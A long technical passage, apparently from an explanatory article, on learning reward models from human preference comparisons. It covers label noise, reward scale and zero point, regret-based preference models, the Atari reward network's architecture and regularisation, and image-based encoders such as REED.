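Suppose someone presses the wrong key for a pair whose totals differ by 10. Under the plain loss, this one label adds as much loss as 27 correct labels like the one in the first row, and its gradient is nearly at the maximum. The network can reduce this loss by memorising the pair or by shrinking the gaps between all good and bad clips, and both make the reward worse. With the correction, the loss is about 3 and the gradient almost vanishes, so the label has little effect on the model.

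The correction treats a mistaken label and a justified objection the same way. If the reward model has wrongly become certain that some behaviour is good, a correct label against that behaviour has almost no effect on it. The model then has to learn from pairs about which it is less certain.

An annotator who answers at random 10 per cent of the time gets 5 per cent of obvious pairs wrong, which is at the lower end of the error rates Ibarz and colleagues observed in their annotators. When the researchers added errors to synthetic labels at similar rates, performance fell little in most games but considerably in Montezuma's Revenge.

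### Zero, scale and size

Even unlimited labels would leave some properties of the reward undetermined. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises the total for each 25-step clip by $25c$. The difference between two clips' totals stays the same, so the new reward fits the labels equally well.

Comparisons of equally long segments cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by a constant added at every step. This is harmless if every episode has the same length, but it can matter when the agent's behavior affects when an episode ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. An agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal should hurry. If two points are added to the reward for every step, the agent gains one point per step and should avoid the goal forever.

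Christiano and colleagues hid the end of each game from the agent, which also makes the zero point irrelevant. Ibarz and colleagues likewise ran each game as one continuous episode, and replaced the end of the game with a small penalty in their synthetic labels. As a side effect, their agent never learned to surface in Seaquest, because the extra time it could spend shooting earned more reward than the penalty took away.

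The labels do contain some information about the scale of the rewards. Doubling all rewards in the first example would widen the gap to 1.6 and raise the probability from 0.69 to 0.83, so the scale reflects how consistently people choose. If a labeller never makes a mistake, larger rewards keep improving the fit, and something else has to limit them. Ibarz and colleagues add a penalty on the square of the predicted rewards.

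Doubling all rewards doesn't change the agent's best policy, but it may greatly change how the learning algorithm behaves. Christiano and colleagues' Atari algorithm gives the agent a small bonus for varying its actions. Very large rewards would make this bonus negligible, and very small ones would leave the agent acting almost at random. The researchers therefore shift the rewards to an average of zero and rescale them to a standard deviation of 0.05 in Atari and 1 in robotics. If the reward model's raw outputs average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, an output of 0.7 is two standard deviations above average, so an Atari agent receives a reward of 0.10.

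The value of 0.05 is a practical choice. It let Christiano and colleagues keep the training settings that worked with the real game reward. Ibarz and colleagues arrived at it by experiment, and they repeat the normalisation every 100,000 agent steps, using the labelled clips, so that the scale stays steady while the reward model changes.

Normalisation cannot recover the relative sizes of rewards, because the label is the same whether the preferred clip's reward is slightly higher or much higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would err less often as the difference grew. They would choose a clip with a total reward of 11 over one with 10 only 73 per cent of the time, but would almost always choose 100 over 10. The error rate therefore carries information about relative sizes, which is lost if the labeller never errs.

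Knox and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of error-free comparisons of summed reward can fail to determine the best policy. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some amount. The gamble has a higher average reward than the safe option if the win is worth 11, but a lower one if it is worth 9. In both cases the labeller ranks the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, so the labels are identical.

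Clips with several events can help establish how much the events are worth relative to each other. If a person prefers a clip with three hits to a clip with one rescued diver, the rescue is worth less than the three hits.

### Which moment earned the choice

A single label pushes the predicted reward at all 25 steps of a clip equally, whether they show the decisive shot or empty water. A reward of 1 at the hit and 0 elsewhere fits the choice as well as a reward of 0.04 at every step, because both add up to 1. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called credit assignment.

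Other clips usually help to identify which frames led to a preference. Some begin after a hit and some end just before one. Empty water appears in both preferred and rejected clips, so the updates that raise and lower its predicted reward tend to cancel. The comparisons can't separate a hit from something that always accompanies it. If the submarine always turns towards a fish before firing, the network may reward the turn as well.

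In the robotics experiments, agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have given credit to behaviour that usually precedes success, which would give agents useful feedback sooner. However, such a reward can also credit preparation that doesn't lead to success.

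In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) proposes asking the labeller which time steps mattered. His method measures how much small changes in the input affect the predicted reward at each step, and adds a loss when this pattern differs from the steps the labeller marked. A second loss favours explanations that rely on few steps. He tested it on three simulated walking and running robots, with 700 comparisons each. Average performance during training was higher than the baseline's on all three, but the difference exceeded the variation between runs only on Hopper. Both methods eventually reached the same return.

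A program, rather than a person, marked the steps. It derived the marks from a policy that had already learned the task, so they may be much better than marks from someone watching a video. The robots' observations were also lists of quantities, so it remains unclear how well the method works with images. Another weakness is that sensitivity to the input is different from reward, because a step can have a high predicted reward that hardly changes when the input does. Marking steps also takes time that the labeller could spend on more comparisons.

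### Do people compare summed reward?

Everything so far assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Knox and colleagues doubt this. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The second shows a car that escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total reward because it contains no damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

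They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that perfect play would earn from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return from taking action $a$ first and playing perfectly afterwards. The regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t \left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

An optimal action adds nothing to a clip's regret, and a mistake adds the amount of expected reward it loses. Consider an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the agent has used two steps and needs two more to return to where it started. Regret and total reward also differ in the gamble described earlier. If the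 gamble is worth taking on average, a person judging by regret prefers it even when it loses.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van crosses a grid, pays for each step, earns 50 dollars at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. After they excluded people who had not understood the game, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained. They used the game's actual rewards to predict these choices. The average prediction loss on choices held back for testing was 0.62 with summed reward and 0.57 with regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

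The regret model clearly fits people's choices better than the summed-reward model, but neither fits well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means that it typically gave a probability of 0.57 to the choice a person made, compared with 0.54 for the summed-reward model. With roughly 18 to 90 choices to learn from, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-perfect play more often than those learned under the summed-reward model, and with 180 or more, both always did. Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random play without that data.

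The task may favour regret, because its players had practised on maps designed to teach them what each behaviour was worth. A contractor who has played Seaquest for five minutes may not know what perfect play looks like. Instructions could matter too, since the 2017 rule to judge only what happens in the clip is close to asking for summed reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and the interface can lead people to judge by either regret or summed reward.

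Tests with synthetic labellers cannot settle the question, even when the labellers are imperfect. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) simulates 100 labellers for each task. They differ in how randomly they choose, how much weight they give to the end of a clip, how often they reverse an answer, and how small a gap must be for them to call it a tie, but they all base their choices on the reward inside the clip.

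Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation for why the standard method works even if people do judge by regret. When the method fits numbers summed over each clip to choices based on regret, it learns the optimal advantage, $Q^*-V^*$, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Used as a reward, a perfectly learned advantage leads to the same best policy as the true reward. It also makes learning easier, because the agent receives a negative reward immediately after each mistake. In simulated grid worlds, agents learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward.

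The unknown zero point can make this fail. If the learned numbers are slightly too high, an agent that can move in a circle may collect reward forever and never finish its task. If they are too low, it may end an episode that it should continue. Using the numbers as reward gave a different result from choosing the action with the highest number in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the direction expected from this bias. Extending some training segments past the end of an episode, with the reward there fixed at 0, brought the numbers closer to their proper zero but did not remove the bias. The bias mostly does not affect Atari agents trained without episode endings.

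A reward model based on regret also takes a lot of computation to train. Each change to the reward changes the optimal policy, so $V^*$ and $Q^*$ must be updated too. The 2022 experiments used an approximation that works for small grids and simple rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that regret fits human choices better, but describes summed reward as appealing because it is simpler to learn with and much research builds on it.

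### Learning the policy without a reward model

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this expense by dropping the reward model. They use a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent also earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. There, the advantage of an action is a constant $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the probability that the best policy $\pi^*$ takes it:

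$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

Regret is the negative sum of the advantages, so the policy's own log-probabilities can replace the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. Leaving out the discount factor, the probability of choosing clip 1 becomes

$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha\left[\sum_t\ln\pi(a^1_t\mid s^1_t)-\sum_t\ln\pi(a^2_t\mid s^2_t)\right]\right)}$$

The cross-entropy loss then trains the policy directly, without trial and error, by making the actions in the preferred clip more probable relative to those in the rejected clip. This also fixes the zero point, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, and adding a constant to all their logarithms would change that sum.

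Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. For each task, they recorded 2,500 attempts by policies that succeeded about half the time, cut the recordings into 64-step segments, and used a program to label pairs of segments by regret. In one version, the policy's only input was 64-by-64-pixel images. They compared the method mainly with P-IQL, which learned a reward model from the same labels and then trained a policy on the recorded data.

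When trained on images with a label for every possible pair of segments, Contrastive Preference Learning beat P-IQL on four of the six tasks and tied on a fifth. With one label for every two segments, the two did about equally well on most tasks. Contrastive Preference Learning used 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours for P-IQL.

The reduction in computing is convincing, but the higher success rates depend on an unrealistic number of labels. The 2,500 segments form about 3.1 million pairs. Even an efficient sorting procedure would need about 25,000 comparisons to rank the segments, which would take about 33 hours at 750 comparisons an hour. The labels also followed the regret model exactly, as the theory requires. Hejna and colleagues argue that such labels should help P-IQL too, because the advantage makes a good reward.

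They also used real human labels, 100 or 500 per dataset, though only for state-based walking and hopping robots. Because the method needed more labels than this, they first trained a network to predict the person's choices between whole segments, then used its predictions as additional labels. Their method scored 109 on one Hopper dataset, against 89 for P-IQL, but only 48 against 72 on one Walker dataset. They suspect that the Walker labels did not follow regret, because a single person produced them using rules fixed in advance. If so, the right model depends on how the labeller judges segments, and a method built entirely on regret can do poorly when the labeller judges them another way.

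An agent without a reward model also has no way to score new behaviour. Hejna and colleagues worked only with recorded data and left collecting feedback during training to future work. The Atari agents of 2017 could keep practising between labels because the reward model scored every new screen.

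## The network that reads the images

The reward model in the Atari experiments is a small convolutional network that Christiano and colleagues designed in 2017. Ibarz and colleagues kept its layers a year later. The network has to learn what a torpedo hit looks like from a few thousand choices between clips.

### From 28,224 numbers to one

The input is the last four screen images in greyscale, each 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. The simplest network would connect each number to every unit in its first layer. With 64 units, that layer alone would need 1.8 million weights, and what it learned about a torpedo on the left of the screen would not apply to the same torpedo on the right.

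A convolutional layer uses small filters instead. A first-layer filter has a 7 by 7 grid of weights for each of the four images, 196 in total. The network places the filter over a corner of the screen, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, and adds up the products. The sum becomes one entry in a new grid, called a feature map. The network then shifts the filter by three pixels, a distance called the stride, and computes the next entry. The weights stay the same at every position, so what a filter learns about torpedoes in one part of the screen also applies elsewhere.

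Stacking the frames lets such a filter respond to movement. Suppose its weight for the centre pixel is −1 in the oldest image and +1 in the newest, and all its other weights are 0. The sum is zero over a still, dark background, positive where a bright object has just arrived, and negative where one has just left. A torpedo moving right therefore produces a positive entry to the right of a negative one, and later layers can respond to that pattern.

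The first layer has 16 filters, each of which produces one feature map. The network then multiplies every negative entry by 0.01 and leaves the positive ones unchanged, a step known as a leaky ReLU. Without such steps, all the layers together would amount to a single weighted sum of pixels. Each of the next three convolutional layers applies filters to the previous layer's maps, combining simple patterns into larger ones. An entry in the last set of maps depends on a patch of 43 by 43 pixels, which is about half the width of the screen and large enough to contain a submarine and the fish in front of it.

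A filter of width $k$ that moves with stride $s$ across a map of width $n$ can take $\lfloor (n-k)/s \rfloor + 1$ positions. For the first layer, 77/3 rounded down is 25, so the map is 26 entries wide. The table assumes no padding around the edges, and its weight counts include the constant that each filter or unit adds to its sum.

| Layer | Filter | Stride | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
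| Convolution 1 | 7 × 7 | 3 | 26 × 26 × 16 | 3,152 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 11 × 11 × 16 | 6,416 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 9 × 9 × 16 | 2,320 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 × 16 | 2,320 |
| Fully connected | – | – | 64 | 50,240 |
| Reward | – | – | 1 | 65 |

The network has 64,513 weights. More than three quarters of them connect the last maps, which hold 784 numbers, to a layer of 64 units. This layer has separate weights for each position on the maps, so the reward can depend on both what happens and where. For example, a submarine at the surface can earn a different reward from one on the sea bed.

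### Twelve weights for every label

With 5,500 labels, the network has nearly twelve weights per label, and each label carries at most about one bit. Neural networks often work well with more weights than examples, but they can also memorise. Any two clips differ in some accidental way, such as the position of a fish in the background, that would account for the answer. The network has many chances to find that difference during training. Ibarz and colleagues began with 50,000 batches of 16 pairs. They trained on only about 316 of the first 500 labels, so each of those pairs came up about 2,500 times unless they had added automatic labels.

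To detect memorisation, both teams held back about 37 per cent (1/e) of the labels and never trained on them. A memorised answer lowers the loss on the training labels but not on the held-out ones. The teams used the gap between the two losses to adjust a penalty on the squares of the network's weights, which discourages large weights unless they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty grows when the held-out loss is more than 1.5 times the training loss and shrinks when it is less than 1.1 times. Ibarz and colleagues changed the penalty by 0.1 per cent per learning step, so doubling it took about 700 steps.

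Each label takes a person several seconds, so holding labels out of training sacrifices a lot of human work. Ibarz and colleagues trained their network on only about 4,300 of their 6,800 labels. Christiano and colleagues lost less because they trained three networks, each with its own held-out set, so a label held out from one network could still train another.

Several other safeguards add noise. Dropout sets a random selection of a layer's outputs to zero during training, so the network cannot rely on any single feature. Ibarz and colleagues dropped entire feature maps, presumably because neighbouring entries in a map are so similar that dropping one removes little information. Batch normalisation rescales each map by its mean and spread over the current batch, mainly to keep training stable, but this also makes the output for an image vary slightly with the other images in the batch. Ibarz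 and colleagues also added random noise of amplitude 0.1 to the pixels, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, which makes it harder to recognise a clip by faint details.

The penalty on the square of the predicted rewards limits their scale and makes the network less likely to fit one odd label by giving a few images a very large reward. The allowance for random answers has a similar effect.

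Despite these restrictions, the network could fit most games with its 64,513 weights. The training loss came close to the lowest possible value in BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but stayed 50 to 100 per cent above it in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest. However, a low training loss does not show that the network learned the right features.

### When the image gives the answer away

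The network can also predict the correct label from parts of the image that the experimenters did not want it to use, most obviously the score display. Its input is four successive frames, so it could detect a reward from a change in the digits without reading them. Because a synthetic labeller prefers the clip with more points, a network that only detected these changes would predict many of the labels without recognising anything in the game.

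Besides blacking out the score, Christiano and colleagues covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider, which falls when the player shoots one, and the speedometer in Enduro, where points depend on speed. Both displays would have given the reward model information about the score. They were hidden to make the games resemble tasks that have no score. Outside a benchmark, there would be no reason to hide a useful gauge from the reward model.

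The on-screen score has to be blanked in exactly the same way in the recorded demonstrations and in the agent's frames. Ibarz and colleagues once blanked it slightly differently in the two, and the agent's score fell to zero in the games that depended heavily on demonstrations. They added noise and more regularisation to the agent to try to make it less sensitive, but this hurt its performance significantly.

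The timing of an episode's end can also leak information about the task. In the standard robotics tasks, an episode stops when the robot falls over. Suppose the reward model has learned nothing and gives every step a reward of 1. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Christiano and colleagues used for robotics, a robot that never falls collects a return of 200, while one that falls after 50 steps collects about 44. The agent would learn to stay upright without any labels. If the reward were −1 at every step, it would learn to fall as soon as possible.

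They therefore let the robotics episodes continue after a fall and instead added a penalty to the ground-truth reward. The agent could learn about this penalty only through the labels. They also hid the end of each Atari game from the agent, and the synthetic labels penalised reaching the end in every game except Pong. These changes made the tasks harder than the usual versions and the results better evidence that the agents learned from the comparisons.

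### Rewards that depend on the past

Hiding the score removes information that the network should not have. A harder problem is that the current observation can lack information the network needs. Four frames cover a quarter of a second, so the network cannot predict a reward that depends on an earlier event unless that event has left a visible trace.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built small navigation tasks with non-Markovian rewards, which depend on more than the current state and action. In one, an agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has first collected a key elsewhere. The observation contains the agent's position but not whether it has the key. In another, the agent loses a point for each step at the treasure during the first 50 steps and earns a point for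 each step there afterwards, but the observation contains no clock.

Their remedy is a reward model with a memory. A hidden state $h$, which is a short list of numbers, changes at every step, and the reward depends on it:

$$h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t),\qquad \hat r_t=R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1})$$

Both functions are learned. The memory is an LSTM, a recurrent network with adjustable gates that control how much of the old list it keeps. The memory can represent facts about the environment, such as the key, or facts about the viewer, whose opinion of a step may depend on what came before. The agent also needs the hidden state, because from its position alone it cannot tell whether to head for the key or the treasure, however accurate the reward is.

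Agents trained with these models matched or exceeded agents that had access to the true hidden state and reward. But the models learned from exact numerical returns supplied by a program, which are much more informative than choices between clips. Early and colleagues also knew in advance that a memory of two numbers would be enough for each task. For images with preference labels, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) also uses an LSTM, which reads a sequence of observations before a second network predicts the reward.

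Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed the formula for the choice itself. They replaced the plain total over a clip with a weighted one:

$$S=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, computes both factors. The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on all the steps of the clip up to $t$. The importance weight $w_t$ depends on the entire clip, including what happens after $t$, and the weights add up to 1. A single moment can therefore account for most of a choice, just as a person might judge a clip mainly by a crash in it.

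They labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per dataset themselves and trained agents on recorded data. The observations were lists of quantities rather than images. The table's first two rows give normalised scores and the third gives success rates in per cent, each averaged over four datasets. The columns to the right of the benchmark's reward show results for reward models learned from the same human labels.

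| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | No history | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The advantage is large in the maze. In the second row, it comes mostly from one Hopper dataset, where the transformer scored 85 and the model without history scored 12, with the latter varying enormously between runs. On the two Walker datasets, the two models scored within two points of each other. The LSTM also had access to history but did worse on the robot arm than the model without it, so access to history alone does not explain the gains.

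The gains also don't show that people's choices depend on history. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a synthetic labeller that adds up the reward of each step, and the transformer did well there too. They suggest that the transformer produces a reward that is easier to learn from. They fit the weighted total to the choices but then discard the weights and train the agent on $\hat r_t$ alone, so thereward the agent learns from doesn't match the quantity they fitted.

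Their clearest example of why memory helps the reward model is a double backflip. After 300 comparisons, Hopper learned to turn over twice in each jump, which it failed to do when the reward model had no history. The robot can have the same posture halfway through its first rotation as halfway through its second, and only its earlier movement distinguishes the two.

### What more labels cannot repair

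Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) give a general theory of this problem in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. Their theory is about a learner that sees too little, whereas Lang and colleagues' was about a person who does. Two histories can end in the same observation although the true states differ, as with the real and the false grasp seen from one camera, and a reward model without memory must then give them the same score. In the key task, if half of the visits to the treasure in the training clips were made with the key, such a model might learn a reward of 0.5 for being there. The agent could then collect that reward without fetching the key, and more labels of the same kind would not change this.

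The theoretical solution is to replace the observation with a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every possible state given the whole history. The expected reward is then

$$r_b(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$$

If the belief assigns probability 0.8 to having the key, being at the treasure is worth 0.8. To update the belief, the learner first predicts where each possible state would lead after the latest action. It then raises the probability of the states that make the new observation likely and lowers the probability of the others.

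These updates require a model of the environment, which the learner also has to estimate from data. Errors in that model enter the belief at every step and could accumulate. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error stays bounded if the environment is random enough to wash out old mistakes. They then bound the error in the learned reward, which in simplified form is

$$\text{error}\;\lesssim\;c_1\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}+c_2\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\zeta}}+c_3\sqrt{\zeta}$$

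Here $d$ is the number of features in the reward, $N$ the number of comparisons, $\epsilon$ the average error in the beliefs, and $\zeta$ a regularisation constant. Only the first term shrinks as people label more clips. With the value of $\zeta$ that they prescribe, the other two are roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ when $\epsilon$ is small. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the first term, but halving the other two requires reducing $\epsilon$ to a quarter of its value. Because the bound is an upper bound, it cannot prove that an error will remain. The argument about identical observations is stronger here because it rules out a correct reward whatever the number of labels.

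The condition on randomness excludes many of the environments in this field. Let $\kappa_P$ be the smallest overlap between the next states that can follow from two different states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ the smallest overlap between the observations that two states produce. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem requires

$$(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1$$

If every action has a fixed outcome and different states lead to different outcomes, $\kappa_P$ is 0 and the left side cannot fall below 1. Atari games and robot simulators are close to this case. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments. Their theory also assumes a finite number of states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They tested the reward bound on an artificial problem with 20 states and no images, adding errors to the beliefs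 by hand. The reward error fell with more comparisons and was generally larger when the beliefs were worse.

For a pixel-based agent, the theory can help diagnose errors in the reward model. If the model keeps making the same mistake as labels accumulate, a longer history or another camera may help more than another hour of comparisons.

### A larger encoder in 2026

The encoder is the part of the network that compresses the image. In the 2017 design, it consists of the four convolutional layers. Ibarz and colleagues tried pretrained layers in 2018 and gained little. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses ResNet18, a standard convolutional network with about 11 million weights, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. ResNet18 turns each image into 512 numbers, and a small network with two layers of 256 units turns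 these into a reward.

Zhou and Biyik first adjust all the weights with 150 labelled pairs, then freeze the encoder so that later labels change only the small network at the end. On three simulated robotics tasks, this model predicted held-out synthetic labels about as well as an ensemble of networks. Zhou and Biyik did not report training agents on these image-based rewards, so it is unclear how accurate the rewards would remain once an agent tried to maximise them.

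Their encoder is about 170 times the size of the entire 2017 network, but it appears to receive less information about movement. Each step is a single colour image, and for the later updates they average the 512 numbers over the ten steps of a clip. The average ignores order, so a clip of a robot walking forwards gives the same result when played in reverse. The 2017 network takes four stacked frames, which would differ between the original and reversed clips.

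## Learning from few labels when the input is an image

Zhou and Biyik started their image-based reward model with 150 labelled pairs and their state-based models with 8. An image-based model has to learn to recognise what is in the images as well as what people want, and learning the former from preference labels takes many labels. Much of the research since 2018 has therefore been on learning it from other sources, such as the agent's unlabelled experience.

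### The measured cost of pixels

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran the same tasks with two kinds of reward model, one given the simulator's exact quantities and the other given 50-by-50-pixel images. Their baseline was PEBBLE, a 2021 method in which the agent keeps learning from stored past experience. A synthetic labeller answered every comparison correctly.

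The reported metric is the normalised return, which is the ground-truth reward the agent earned divided by the reward of an agent trained directly on the ground truth. This ratio is averaged over the whole training run, so an agent that learns slowly scores low even if it ends up performing well.

With 500 labels on Walker-walk, the baseline reached 0.74 from states and 0.11 from images. On Cheetah-run, where a simulated robot should run fast, it reached 0.86 from states and 0.02 from images. Increasing the number of labels on Walker-walk from 50 to 1,000 raised the state-based result from 0.21 to 0.85, but the image-based result only from 0.06 to 0.11.

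With 500 labels, the image-based baseline scored 0.11 on Walker-walk and 0.23 on Quadruped-walk, where a four-legged robot should walk. A robot that stands upright without moving would score higher on both. According to the reward formulas that Cao and colleagues give for these benchmark tasks, it would earn a sixth of the maximum reward in Walker-walk and half in Quadruped-walk.

Metcalf and colleagues don't say outright whether the agent also received images, but they specify an image encoder only for the reward model. The agent and the one it was compared with therefore apparently both still received exact quantities. If so, the gap measures only the performance lost when the reward model uses images. An agent that also had to learn from images would face a further difficulty.

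In another respect, the gap probably overstates how much image input hurts performance. The reward networks were trained without a penalty on large weights, and their published code contains no dropout, although both helped keep the Atari reward models from memorising their labels. Metcalf and colleagues also don't mention stacking frames. If the reward model received one image at a time, it had no information about speed, which would help explain why Cheetah-run had the worst result.

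### Learning to predict the next image

REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics) addresses the shortage of labels by training its encoder on all of the agent's experience, labelled or not. A Walker-walk run lasts 500,000 steps, but 500 labels on pairs of 50-step clips cover at most 50,000 of them, and 50 labels cover at most 5,000.

The encoder, with three convolutional layers and one linear layer, compresses an image of the walker into 20 numbers. A separate layer turns the walker's action into 10 numbers. Another network combines the two into a joint representation, from which a single linear layer predicts the encoding of the next image. Metcalf and colleagues kept this last step simple so that the joint representation has to capture how the walker moves.

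Small additional layers then convert the predicted and the actual encoding into two vectors, $\hat y$ and $y$, and training makes them agree. Metcalf and colleagues tried two losses. The distillation loss is

$$L_{\text{dist}}=-\cos\left(\hat y,\operatorname{sg}(y)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The symbol sg means "stop gradient", so training adjusts the prediction and treats the target as fixed.

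This loss has a trivial solution. If the encoder gives every image the same vector, the prediction is always right, the loss reaches its minimum of −1, and the encoder has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. The contrastive loss guards against it by requiring the correct match to stand out from others in the same batch. In slightly simplified form it is

$$L_{\text{con}}=-\ln\frac{\exp(\cos(\hat y,y)/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\cos(\hat y_k,y)/\tau)}$$

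where the sum runs over the candidates in the batch and $\tau$ is 0.005. Suppose there are two candidates, and the correct one has a cosine of 0.95 and the other 0.94. Dividing the difference by 0.005 gives 2, so the correct candidate counts $e^2\approx7.4$ times as much and the loss is 0.13. Even a small difference in similarity has a large effect. If the encoder gave every image the same vector, 256 candidates would all count equally and the loss would be ln 256, or 5.5, so collapsing no longer pays.

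After this training, the reward model starts with the encoder's weights and an added linear layer that outputs the reward, then learns from the preference labels in the usual way. On Walker-walk, the cycle repeats every 20,000 steps, before the system selects new clips for labelling.

The table gives normalised returns with 500 labels. The REED columns are for the contrastive loss, and the augmentation column is for a different way of training the encoder on unlabelled images.

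| Task | Baseline, states | Baseline, images | Augmentation, images | REED, images | REED, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.94 |

On Walker-walk, REED recovered about three quarters of the return that the baseline lost when its input changed from states to images. REED also improved the state-based result, so its own return was still about a third lower with images than with states.

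Metcalf and colleagues emphasise that REED did better on Quadruped-walk with 50 labels than the baseline did with 500. Their table gives 0.53 for REED and 0.23 for the baseline, although their text puts the baseline at 36 per cent. A robot that just stands upright would score at least 0.5, so REED's score with 50 labels does not show that the robot learned to walk.

### Prediction compared with image augmentation

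REED's encoder trains on far more images than the baseline's, and that alone might explain the gain. To check, Metcalf and colleagues used image augmentation to train another encoder on the agent's experience. It received each image with an altered copy, made mainly by cropping and resizing, and learned to encode the two similarly. It used the distillation loss but learned nothing about actions or what happens next.

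With 1,000 labels on Walker-walk, augmentation raised the return from 0.11 to 0.46, compared with 0.61 to 0.68 for the two versions of REED. With 50 labels, augmentation made no difference, while REED reached 0.18 to 0.28. This is good evidence that prediction itself helps, particularly when labels are scarce. However, on Cheetah-run with 250 labels, augmentation scored 0.14, as good as the contrastive version of REED and twice as good as the distillation version. This result is in Metcalf and colleagues' own table, although they say that REED always did better than augmentation.

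Training on cropped images makes the encoder insensitive to the robot's exact position in the image. Predicting the next image instead requires the encoder to represent where the legs are and how an action moves them, information that matters more for judging a walk.

Successive images look very similar in Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, so Metcalf and colleagues had the encoder predict five steps ahead instead of one. These tasks also took many more labels. With 20,000 labels on Button-press, the baseline reached only 0.33, while REED reached 0.58 with the distillation loss and 0.42 with the contrastive loss. A person giving 750 labels an hour would need almost 27 hours to provide that many.

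Collapse was surprisingly less of a problem with images. The distillation version often collapsed on the state-based robot-arm tasks, where the average cosine similarity between stored observations was 0.9. With images, the average similarity was 0.7 and the encoder did not collapse.

Part of the gain on these tasks may come from a change to the network rather than from prediction. REED encodes the observation and the action separately before combining them, which the original PEBBLE reward network does not. Metcalf and colleagues tested this change alone, with states as input, and concluded that it made no meaningful difference. This holds for the walking tasks, but on Button-press with 2,500 labels, the new network alone scored 0.58, compared with 0.49 for REED and 0.37 for the baseline.

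Two tasks were not learned well from images. Scores on Cheetah-run never exceeded 0.23. On Sweep-into, where the arm has to sweep a puck into a hole, scores stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 with 20,000 labels, with or without REED, although the state-based baseline reached 0.53.

### Getting labels without asking anyone

Six years before REED, Ibarz and colleagues also noticed that every screen the agent sees can serve as an unlabelled example. They tried a semi-supervised method, which learns from both labelled and unlabelled data. It trains a network to match the outputs of a running average of its earlier versions, including on examples without labels. The method hardly reduced the number of labels they needed and made training less stable.

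They suggested this might be because the method doesn't suit Atari's graphics, or because reward learning doesn't suit semi-supervision, since the reward can change abruptly between images that look almost the same. An image of a torpedo just in front of the submarine differs by only a few pixels from one in which the torpedo has just hit it. A method based on the assumption that similar images have similar values will tend to blur this distinction.

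*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) had more success by applying the idea to comparisons between clips. Its reward model predicts which clip is better in unlabelled pairs drawn from the agent's past experience. If the model gives its prediction a probability of at least 99 per cent, or 99.9 per cent on some tasks, the prediction becomes a pseudo-label, and the model trains on it as if a person had given it. Each training batch starts with four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, but the system discards those below the threshold.

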